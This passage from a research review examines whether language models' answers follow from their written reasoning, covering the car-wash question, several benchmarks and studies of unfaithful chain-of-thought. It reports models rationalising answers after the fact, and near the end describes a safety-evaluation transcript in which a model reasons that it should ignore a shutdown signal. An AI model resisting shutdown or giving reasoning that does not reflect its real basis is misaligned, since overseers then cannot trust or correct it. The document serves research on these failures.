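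The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of putting the answer before or after the reasoning. In the InterviewMate prompt, the model plays a job candidate, most answers are meant to be 30 to 60 words, and many rules cover quoting figures exactly. The prompt includes the instruction "Lead with specifics", but the version printed in the appendix has no instruction to give the answer first. The two profiles shared all of these instructions and still produced 0 and 6 right answers, so something other than order must also matter. Liu and colleagues changed only the order on pronoun questions and found that putting the reasoning first did not reliably help.

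The result of 100 out of 100 also has a gap, because Jo did not run Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, and the newer model might have done well on its own. The other samples are small, with 20 replies each, and a program scored them by matching 14 phrases for driving and 9 for walking. An earlier version of that program, in the February study, had looked for only one word for each option and marked every reply that discussed both as ambiguous. Jo was also testing Jo's own product, InterviewMate, but the results were bad for it, and the second paper withdraws the first one's suggestion that the experiments had validated its design.

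### How far a model would walk to a car wash

Most wrong answers never mention the car, so the text of the reply gives little to go on. Li and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the model preferred each answer. They took seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can read off, added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

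This is a log-odds score. It is zero when the two words are equally probable, positive when "walk" is more probable and negative when "drive" is. Each point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7, so a score of +2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable. The researchers wrote the question in six ways, with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability every time, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The highest average is equivalent to odds of nearly a million to one. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability every time, with an average of −2.4.

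The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible when the shop is near and driving when it is far. There are two ways the need to bring the car could affect the score:

- It could decide the answer. The score for the car wash would then be negative at every distance, since the user has to drive whether the car wash is 10 metres away or 10 kilometres.
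- It could merely shift a preference that depends on distance. The score for the car wash would then follow the score for coffee, but lower down, so that s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ, where δ is a negative number that stays about the same at every distance.

The results look much more like a shift.

| Model | Score for the car wash at 10 m | Score for coffee at 10 m | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving to coffee from |
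|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favours walking less strongly for the car wash than for coffee, so the purpose of the trip has some effect. But the effect is too small to change the answer. The model starts to favour driving only when the car wash is 2 kilometres away, where the distance alone is nearly enough to make it favour driving.

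GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right, but its score also falls as the distance grows. Its preference for walking is weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving is enough to produce the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that someone who tested only the original question would wrongly credit this model with reasoning about the car.

A larger poll shows how a long distance can lead models to the right answer for the wrong reason. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of 46 models chose driving. Amazon's Nova Lite's stated reason, for example, was that 8.5 kilometres would be a long and tiring walk, which would apply equally to a trip for coffee.

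The case for a shift is good but not quite as clear as Li and colleagues suggest. They rely on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash, but scores can rise and fall together even when the gap between them changes. For Qwen3-8B, the gap is 8.8 points at 10 metres and 4.9 on average. A large enough shift can also produce the right answer at every distance. In a similar experiment about carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, although their scores still varied with it.

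The scores also come from models that had to answer at once, without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B never preferred driving to the coffee shop, even when it was 100 kilometres away, and it seems very unlikely to recommend such a walk after reasoning about it. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six wordings here but chose it only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test. The format of the question evidently matters a great deal, and these figures do not measure how often a model contradicts its own written reasoning.

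### Walking to the car wash for a gift card

To find out how widely models miss hidden constraints, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and tested 14 models on them. The prompts cover five types of constraint. A presence constraint requires an object to be at the destination, as with the car. In the other four types, the means can't do the job, a precondition isn't met, the place doesn't offer the service, or a step or opening time prevents the plan from working. On the questions where a constraint applied, average accuracy was 61.5 per cent for presence constraints and between 81.7 and 93.3 per cent for the other types. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1 per cent of the presence questions right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6 per cent and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4 per cent.

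Accuracy also rose as the distracting detail became weaker, from 70.0 per cent with a strong cue such as "literally 50 meters" to 84.3 per cent with a weak one. But the car wash prompts in this comparison left out the sentence about wanting to wash the car, and still only "drive" counted as correct. A person who reads only that the car wash is 50 metres from someone's front door could reasonably recommend walking.

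A more general problem affects any test that asks only questions where the constraint applies. A model that always chooses the cautious option, driving, would get every one of them right. Li and colleagues therefore pair each question with a version where the constraint is gone. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for instance, has no need of the car. A model that reasons about the constraint should answer "drive" to the original and "walk" to the gift card version. The measure is called selectivity:

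S = pA − pR

pA is the probability that the model chooses driving when the constraint is active, and pR is the probability that it chooses driving when the constraint has been removed. Driving is the option that respects the constraint.

Suppose three models each answer both versions ten times. The first chooses driving nine times when the user wants to wash the car and twice when the user wants a gift card, so its selectivity is S = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The second always chooses driving, so it scores 100 per cent on the original question but has S = 1 − 1 = 0. The third always chooses walking and has S = 0 − 0 = 0. A model reaches S = 1 only if it answers both versions correctly every time.

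HOB was not precise enough for this measure because its paired versions differed in many words at once. The researchers built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 pairs that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Human raters had to agree on the preferred action in both versions before a pair could enter the benchmark. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times. These are the results for five of them:

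| | pA | pR | S | pA for presence constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | not reported |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it acted on an absent one in 18 per cent of its answers, which put it fourth by selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate people's performance, because the same ratings were used to choose the questions.

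Presence constraints were again the exception, with an average pA of 0.73 across the ten models, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. This breakdown is based on only 16 scenarios.

Selectivity gives both kinds of error the same weight, but walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip, while driving to fetch a lamp is only a little wasteful. For a user who wants usable advice, GPT-5.4's 0.47 on presence constraints is probably a worse sign than Claude's 18 per cent.

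The paired questions also cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering, the share of HOB prompts it got right all ten times rose from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. But on CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied absent constraints more often. Telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most about 0.01 in each of the four models given that instruction. The 100 right answers in Jo's second study are therefore incomplete evidence, since nobody asked Sonnet 4.6 about a gift card under the same prompt.

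However, CORE-100 may understate how well such prompts work, because it required the choice between A and B on the first line of the reply. A model that did no hidden thinking beforehand had to answer before writing the steps it had been told to write, like the model that opened with "Short answer: Walk."

### Noticing that a task is impossible and planning it anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to counting the contradiction itself. It uses the term salience bias for the tendency to focus on a request's conspicuous details, especially numbers, and overlook what the task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, each padded with numbers that invite calculation, six on average. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station and buying umbrellas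 today to prevent yesterday's rain.

A judge model sorted the replies by whether the tested model noticed the impossibility and what it did next. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, noticing the problem and declining the task in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight models did so in less than 30 per cent. Models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers.

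The judge also recorded replies in which the model pointed out the problem early but still went ahead with the plan or calculation. These made up 13.5 per cent of all replies for Claude Opus 4.7, 21.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 44.0 per cent for GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap, but that figure leaves out all replies in which the model recognised the trap and declined. Including those replies gives about 56 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, based on the published rates.

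Some of these replies may not be contradictions. A model could explain that an electric car takes no petrol and still work out the cost of the trip because the user asked for it. The rates are also weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that strong models had failed and rewrote those where the models noticed the catch. The models used to select the requests included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

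Wu and colleagues then retested the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the story, the models correctly refused in more than 90 per cent of these cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. That is plausible, but the models had already shown that they knew about the problem by mentioning it in their original replies. The same test would have been more informative on replies that never raised an objection.

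Instructions to check first whether a task is feasible raised the success rate of both models that received them. The strictest version, which required an explicit verdict on feasibility before anything else, helped least. The researchers suggest that the models sometimes wrote the verdict but did not use it afterwards. The study included no feasible tasks for comparison, so the instructions may also have made the models refuse feasible ones.

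### Is the question ambiguous?

A common defence of the models is that the question does not say where the car is or why the user is going. The car might already be at the car wash, or the user might want to look at the queue first. People do not all give the expected answer either. Wunderlich had a polling company ask 10,000 people the question, with two buttons and no further context, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models chose driving more often than that over ten tries.

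The poll did not record reasons, so the other 28.5 per cent may have read the question differently or answered too fast. The wording counts against the idea that the car is already at the car wash, because a user whose car was there could not normally choose to drive. Most of the models' explanations don't fit that idea either, since they refer to starting the engine and finding a parking space.

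The defence still has some merit. Li and colleagues dropped 15 scenarios from CORE-100 because human raters or auditors did not approve them even after a rewrite, and judging by its identifier, the car wash scenario was one of them. The paper does not give the reason, which could have been unnatural wording rather than disagreement about the answer. But even in the scenarios that passed, where at least four of five raters agreed on the action, the models did worst on presence constraints. Ambiguity may therefore excuse some wrong answers to the original question, but it can't explain the models' general weakness on these constraints.

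### Results for newer models

Progress since February 2026 has been uneven. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters*, 22 models still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended walking on the grounds that getting into the car and parking would take longer. By July, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence constraints in CORE-100, while GPT-5.4 made the right choice less than half the time.

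These results all date from July 2026 or earlier and do not cover the leading models released since. A broader test suggests that models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind uses Humanity's First Exam to measure the share of easy questions that models answer correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent in December, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. That score covers many questions, so it does not show how the model would answer the car wash question.

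A right answer to the original wording would now prove little. The question and its solution have been widely shared online since February, and a model trained on those pages could repeat the answer from memory. The gift card version would be a better test, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would get it wrong.

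## The same comparison asked in both directions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. In separate conversations, they swapped only the order of the names and asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 tries and to the second in 126 of 200.

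The river is in India, at about 23 degrees north, and the salt flat is in Argentina, at about 24 degrees south. When two places have different latitudes, exactly one is further south, so the two "no" answers cannot both be right. The salt flat is about 47 degrees further south, so the second "no" is wrong.

The model put both places in the right countries each time. In the first trace, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere. In the second, it argued that the places are on different continents, too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. Each trace supports its own answer, so a reader who saw only one would find no inconsistency. But the rule in the first trace implies that the answer to the second question is "yes".

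One could defend the second answer by reading "south of" as "due south of", which makes "no" right both times. To test this, the researchers wrote 2,650 new pairs in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had nearly the same latitude. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still gave clashing answers to 9.1 per cent of these pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 4.7 per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave none by the study's criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not among the six models in this check, so the "due south" reading may still justify some of its answers.

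### How a pair gets flagged

The main test has 4,834 pairs of questions about books, films, people, places and newspaper articles. In one pair, the questions are whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. To make the questions hard, the researchers chose fairly obscure items with fairly close values. They also used a model to remove ambiguous questions. Fifteen models from six developers answered each question ten times, as did a version of Llama that had received only basic training. The researchers prompted them to think step by step before answering yes or no.

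A pair counts as unfaithful, in the paper's terms, if it meets three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This is the same as giving one answer, "yes" or "no", in at least 15 of the 20 replies.
2. Across all questions of that type, such as those asking whether one book is shorter than another, the model's answers depart from an even split by at least 5 per cent. Half of the right answers are "yes", so an unbiased model should stay close to half.
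3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose right answer goes against that general lean.

For the river and the salt flat, accuracy was 99 per cent on one question and at most 37 per cent on the other, a gap of at least 62 points. If the model also tends to answer "no" to questions of this type, the pair meets all three criteria.

A model with a firm but false belief would not meet these criteria. If it thought the Ajay River was in Chile, south of the salt flat, it would get both questions wrong, so its accuracy would be equally low on each. The test therefore separates false beliefs from answers that depend on the order of the names, but it uses only the final answers. Arcuschin and colleagues call this behavioural faithfulness and say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful trace.

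GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49 per cent of pairs flagged, or roughly 650. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, with 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Its rate was 1.84 per cent without thinking and 0.25 per cent with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The 0.04 per cent figure is partly due to the model declining to answer. With the short limit, it failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27 per cent of the questions, compared with 6.5 per cent with the long limit, where it sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no" instead.

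Chance accounts for some of the flagged pairs. A model that guessed at random would give 15 or more "yes" answers out of 20 about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore took the eight models with the lowest rates and collected many more replies to their flagged pairs. On average, 76 per cent of those pairs still met the criteria.

Ambiguity is harder to rule out for these models. Two people who checked samples of the final questions judged 2.0 and 1.5 per cent of the pairs ambiguous. Those figures are well below GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49 per cent, but nine of the sixteen models have rates below 2 per cent. In one pair flagged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the long thinking limit, the question is whether the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad. The Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida 27 square kilometres and the English one 59. Claude mostly answered "yes" in both directions,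 and it tended to cite the smaller figures when they supported that answer. Ambiguity therefore casts much less doubt on the results for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro than on those for the best models.

### Altered facts and switched arguments

When a model gave the same answer to both questions, it had most often changed a fact between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro said that Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and also said the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages in every reply. It put *The Great Hunt* at about 800 pages or more in seven of ten replies to the first question, but at about 600 in all ten replies to the second.

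Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking, did something similar with two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. Asked whether *Taal* came out later, it said yes in 25 of 25 tries. Asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it said yes in 23 of 25. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 each time and dated the other film before or after 1999, whichever made the answer "yes". When the researchers asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* directly, the model without thinking said it didn't know. With thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. It expressed doubt about the dates in about a third of its traces but never in the reply a user would see.

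Each of these traces agrees with its answer. If a fact in a trace is wrong, that trace belongs with the cases of misread premises, even though the model generated the premise itself rather than miscopying it from the question.

In other pairs, the model uses the same facts but changes its standard of comparison, as with the river and the salt flat. When asked whether Carson City in Nevada is north of Cape May County in New Jersey, DeepSeek-R1 mostly answered "no", on the grounds that the county's northern tip lies further north than the city. When asked whether the county is north of the city, it compared the city with the main part of the county and again answered "no". Gemini 1.5 Pro changed the facts themselves when comparing two Californian postcodes. In some replies to one question, it stated that the numbers rise from west to east, and in some replies to the reversed question, it stated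 that they rise from east to west.

A model judge checked every flagged pair for these patterns. The table gives the percentage of all pairs that were flagged, then the percentage of flagged pairs that showed each pattern. A pair can show more than one pattern.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Altered facts | Switched arguments | Answer flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 51.2 | 78.3 | 68.8 |
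| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 67.2 | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | 76.2 | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 35.8 | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | 68.3 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

### The right comparison with the wrong "yes" or "no"

The last column matters most here. In answer flipping, the model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse the "yes" or "no", so one of the two answers must contradict that reasoning.

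Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted its own premises when asked whether Belknap County in New Hampshire is west of Newport County in Rhode Island. It wrote that Newport County is on Rhode Island's eastern coast and that Belknap County is west of that coast. Those premises make the answer "yes", but on the next line the model wrote "NO" and added that Belknap County is east of Newport County. The same kind of slip appeared in five of the ten replies to this question and in none of the replies to the reversed one.

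As in the trace about the cleaner and the farmer, the text contains the fact that settles the question, but the model concludes the opposite.

The paper's lead example of flipping is less clear. Gemini 1.5 Pro concludes that Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, then answers "no". That is a contradiction if the question was whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah. But the paper prints the reply under the reversed question, where "no" is consistent with the model's conclusion.

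The main text describes flipping as less prevalent than the other two patterns, which doesn't match the counts in the appendix. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, the judge found flipping in 93.7 per cent of the flagged pairs, far more than any other pattern. However, the judge applied this label too often. Arcuschin and colleagues compared its labels with those that two people had given to 227 pairs. The judge caught 95 per cent of the pairs with flipping, but a person had given the same label to only 52 per cent of the pairs it labelled as flipping. In some of the disputed cases, the judge was right and the people had missed the flip.

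If those error rates held for every model, flipping would occur in about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flagged pairs and almost 40 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. That is about 1 per cent of all the pairs in the test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are rough. They also don't show how many individual replies contradicted themselves, because each label covers all 20 replies to a pair.

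Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, describe an error that could produce many of these flips. They asked 12 models about the chronological order of artworks and historical figures, the positions of American cities and states, and relations in a family tree. For dates, the model had to complete the sentence "A is … B" with "before" or "after". Sometimes a model analysed B first and correctly worked out how B relates to A. It then put the names back in the question's order without reversing the relation, so "B is before A" became "A is before B". The prompt had told the models not to make conflicting statements.

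This error can occur whenever the trace compares the two items in a different order from the question, so that the model has to convert the result at the end, even if the question doesn't have a "yes" or "no" answer. The researchers noticed a related failure with longitudes written as negative numbers. A model could have the right values, such as −82 and −91 degrees, and still misidentify which place is further east.

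Lin and colleagues measured how far each model was from any consistent ordering. They asked about every pair of items in both directions and worked out a single order that fits most of the answers. The score is

inconsistency = (answers that go against that order) ÷ (N(N − 1) / 2),

where N is the number of items. For 20 artworks the divisor is 190. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score on these, 3.7 per cent, which amounts to 7 conflicting answers. GPT-4o scored 4.2 per cent, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 14.7, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's traces 63.7. The scores also include changes in remembered dates and a general preference for "before" over "after", so they can't show how common the swapped-order error is by itself.

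### Does the lean towards "yes" or "no" come first?

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the form of a question pushes the model towards "yes" or "no" before it starts to reason, and that the model then builds an argument to match. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer settled in this way "pre-committed". General tests for pre-commitment remove or alter the reasoning trace. There is better evidence for the initial bias than for the claim that the model fits its argument to it.

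Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) also found a bias towards negative answers, using a different method, in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave four models the same questions in two formats. In one, the model had to answer "yes" or "no". In the other, it chose between two options with the same meaning, such as a statement and its negation. The models favoured the negative answer more when they had to say "no", so the bias depended more on the form of the answer than on its content. It was strongest when a model didn't know the relevant facts, and telling the model to think step by step made it stronger in most cases. Giving the model the option to say "I don't know" usually made it weaker.

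The pairs in the main test are deliberately about obscure things, so a bias that grows with ignorance could strongly affect the answers. Yet letting models answer "N/A" helped only some of them. The share of flagged pairs fell from 7.42 to 4.76 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only from 13.49 to 12.81 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In the reversed pairs, the same model can favour "yes" for one type of comparison and "no" for another.

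To find out whether the lean exists before the reasoning starts, the researchers recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, while it processed the prompt and before it wrote any of the trace. They then trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of this activity, to predict how often the model answers "yes" to a given type of question. They tested each probe on subjects left out of its training. The best one accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the "yes" rate between types of question.

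The network's state before the first word of reasoning already contains a good deal of information about which way its answers will lean. But the probe predicts the average for a whole type of question, not the model's answer about a particular river. The 67 per cent is also the best result from many combinations of layer and position in the prompt, so it is probably too high. And the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so the probe may be detecting something that correlates with the lean but doesn't cause it.

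The authors raise the main alternative explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. On this view, the model derives its answer from the facts it recalls, but those facts differ each time. The probe result can't rule this out. If questions with "released later than" tend to make the model recall later dates for the film named first, it will lean towards "yes", and a probe could predict that lean from the prompt just as well.

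There is good evidence that recall varies with wording. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare quantities such as the heights of mountains, and separately asked for each quantity. Rewording the direct question changed the number, especially in small models. But the order in which a comparison named the two items also strongly affected which one the model chose, often more than the model's own numbers did. In many of the traces the researchers sampled, the model seemed to have chosen first and produced the numbers afterwards.

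One of their examples fits both explanations. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. Asked which is lower, it first recalled about 1,482 metres for Mount Davis, then wrote that it thought Grand Colombier was higher, and only then put Grand Colombier at about 1,547 metres. It correctly answered Mount Davis. Both numbers changed with the question, as the recall explanation predicts, but the Grand Colombier figure also fitted a guess the model had already written.

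Arcuschin and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. If a model uses the same facts in both directions and only switches its argument, different recall can't be the cause. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18 per cent of those pairs showed switched arguments without altered facts. This figure depends on the least reliable of the judge's three labels. A person agreed with the label for only 32 per cent of the pairs the judge marked as switched arguments, because the judge tended to count small changes of wording as new arguments.

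*Puratchikkaaran* is a stronger case. The model had no settled date for it, and when asked directly it gave years on both sides of 1999. In the comparisons, it gave a date that supported "yes" in 48 of 50 tries, which random guessing would not do. The phrase "released later than" might still have pushed the date toward the side that supports "yes", so even here the answer need not have come before the date. But that effect would favour "yes", so it doesn't explain the pairs in which both answers are "no".

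Answer flipping fits neither explanation well. The facts are the same in both directions, so recall isn't the problem, and a model that built its argument to support a "no" would not write that Belknap County is west of Rhode Island's eastern coast. It seems more likely that the bias affects only the final "yes" or "no" and not the reasoning before it, or that the model fails to convert its result into the order of the question. The second cause would need no prior bias, and it could produce a flagged pair on its own if it happened mostly in one direction.

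A longer trace might correct both causes, and the models that think before answering did have far fewer flagged pairs. Lehmann and colleagues likewise found that thinking made the effect of order negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but not in the smallest one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Illogical steps before right answers on Putnam problems

In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the opposite case, bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. One problem from 2024 asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in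 the trace, ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, 1. A model judge and then a person found steps like this, which the model relied on and never took back, in 13 of its 69 right answers without thinking and 5 of 114 with thinking. Barez and colleagues attribute many right answers after flawed steps to memorised knowledge, though this exam took place after the model's stated training cutoff. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the model was aware of its bad logic, because in a fresh conversation it marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 solutions. But it did the same for 40 of the other 56, so these later judgements are weak evidence of what it had recognised while solving the problem.

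## How often the answer departs from the reasoning

Researchers picked the pronoun questions, altered puzzles and reversed comparisons because models tend to get them wrong. Error rates on them therefore don't measure how often an answer departs from the reasoning on more ordinary questions. Three studies from late 2025 and 2026 counted such departures in other kinds of transcripts. Each used a model to judge the traces, which calls for some caution because GPT-4 scored slightly worse at judging the pronoun traces than a rule that flags every trace.

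### Removing the answer and asking a judge to supply it

Ovalle and colleagues collected about 65,000 traces from Llama and Qwen models answering multiple-choice questions in six languages. The questions come from Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam, and mostly test factual knowledge of subjects such as history, geography and politics. The prompt included "Let's think step by step". Another model translated the non-English replies. The researchers then removed the final answer from each reply and had a judge model, Llama 4 Scout, try to infer it from the question, the options and the remaining text.

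The trace inconsistency rate is the share of traces for which the judge's pick differed from the model's answer. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models, in per cent. (One of the models, Qwen3-32B, appears twice, with and without its thinking mode.)

| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1 | 0.6–2.0 | 3.4–12.9 |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2 | 0.7–2.4 | 8.1–17.1 |
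| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9 | 0.7–1.9 | 9.0–20.6 |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1 | 0.9–2.1 | 13.3–21.8 |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0 | 1.0–2.7 | 11.6–27.0 |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3 | 6.3–8.9 | 18.0–28.1 |

The last column comes closest to showing how often a model states the facts correctly and still answers wrongly, although some of these traces will also contain false facts. The models got 11 to 13 per cent of the English questions wrong. Multiplying each model's error rate by its figure in the last column gives only 0.4 to 1.7 per cent of all English traces. Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate with its thinking mode on, which cut its overall English rate from 2.2 to 0.9 per cent.

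A trace that supports no option also counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure contradiction alone. In one Korean example, Llama 3.3 was asked what fraction of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It wrote that the share was large, that one could choose 40 or 55 per cent, and that more data was necessary. Those statements don't contradict one another, but the model hadn't worked out an answer, so the trace would not have supported any option it chose.

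It is not quite certain that the large run counted inconclusive traces. The paper defines them as failures, but it also mentions keeping only the cases where "the model" returned a letter from A to D. If "the model" means the judge, the inconclusive traces were excluded, and the table shows only cases where the judge chose a different option.

### How far to trust that judge

Two people did the judge's task on a sample of cases. In the 24 cases where they agreed, the judge made the same choice as they did in 15, or 62.5 per cent. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the low rates in the table, because the judge's pick matched the tested model's answer at least 86 per cent of the time in every language. If the 24 cases were typical, the people must have disagreed with the models' answers in roughly a quarter of cases or more, far more often than the judge did. So either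 the sample was unusually hard, or the judge was too lenient and the real rates are considerably higher.

The judge may have been too lenient. Its instructions told it to infer the most likely option even from weak or confused support. It was also given the question, and Llama 4 Scout answers 87 per cent of the English questions correctly by itself. When a trace gave little support for any option, the judge might have picked the correct one by answering the question itself. It would then pass the trace if the answer that followed was right and flag it if the answer was wrong. This could account for part of the large gap between the last two columns.

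The judge also raised false alarms. In one case, the question was where population growth has been greatest. Options A and D both name Africa as the poorest region, but A describes its economic growth as the lowest and D describes it as steady. In the trace, the model rejects A because African economies have grown considerably, and settles on D. The judge picked A, citing the trace's statement that Africa has had significant economic growth, even though that supports D.

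The Korean figures for world history seem to reflect a fault in the data, such as answer options that reached the judge in a different order. Among right answers in that subject, the rates at which the reasoning pointed to another option are between about 44 and 51 per cent in Korean, and no higher than 2 per cent in any other language. The models' accuracy on the Korean questions was normal, at around 85 per cent for most of them, which is hard to believe if half of their reasoning pointed to another option.

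The paper's main finding is that inconsistency is at least twice as common in languages that don't use the Latin script. Without Korean, the average rate for Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian is between 1.6 and 2.2 times the average for English and Spanish, depending on the model. Nearly all of that difference comes from wrong answers, though some of it could also come from the translation. A native speaker found errors in 2 of 30 replies translated from Spanish, but the paper reports no such check for the languages with the highest rates.

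### Six labels for transcripts from safety tests

Safety evaluations test whether a model would deceive people, resist being shut down or behave differently when nobody is watching. Evaluators often read the model's reasoning as evidence of why it acted as it did, but the reasoning is poor evidence if it has no connection to the answer. Santano therefore wrote a scanner, a set of instructions for a model judge (Claude Opus 4.6), that looks for answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

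The scanner first sets aside transcripts with no answer. It then goes through six labels in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits. If none fits, it marks the transcript as consistent. Santano tested the scanner on transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, after editing some of them to plant a fault. In one, the model controls a warehouse robot and reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages. Santano replaced its answer with one that accepts the shutdown.

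| Label, in order of checking | Meaning | Planted cases | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 4 | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible things | 5 | 0% |
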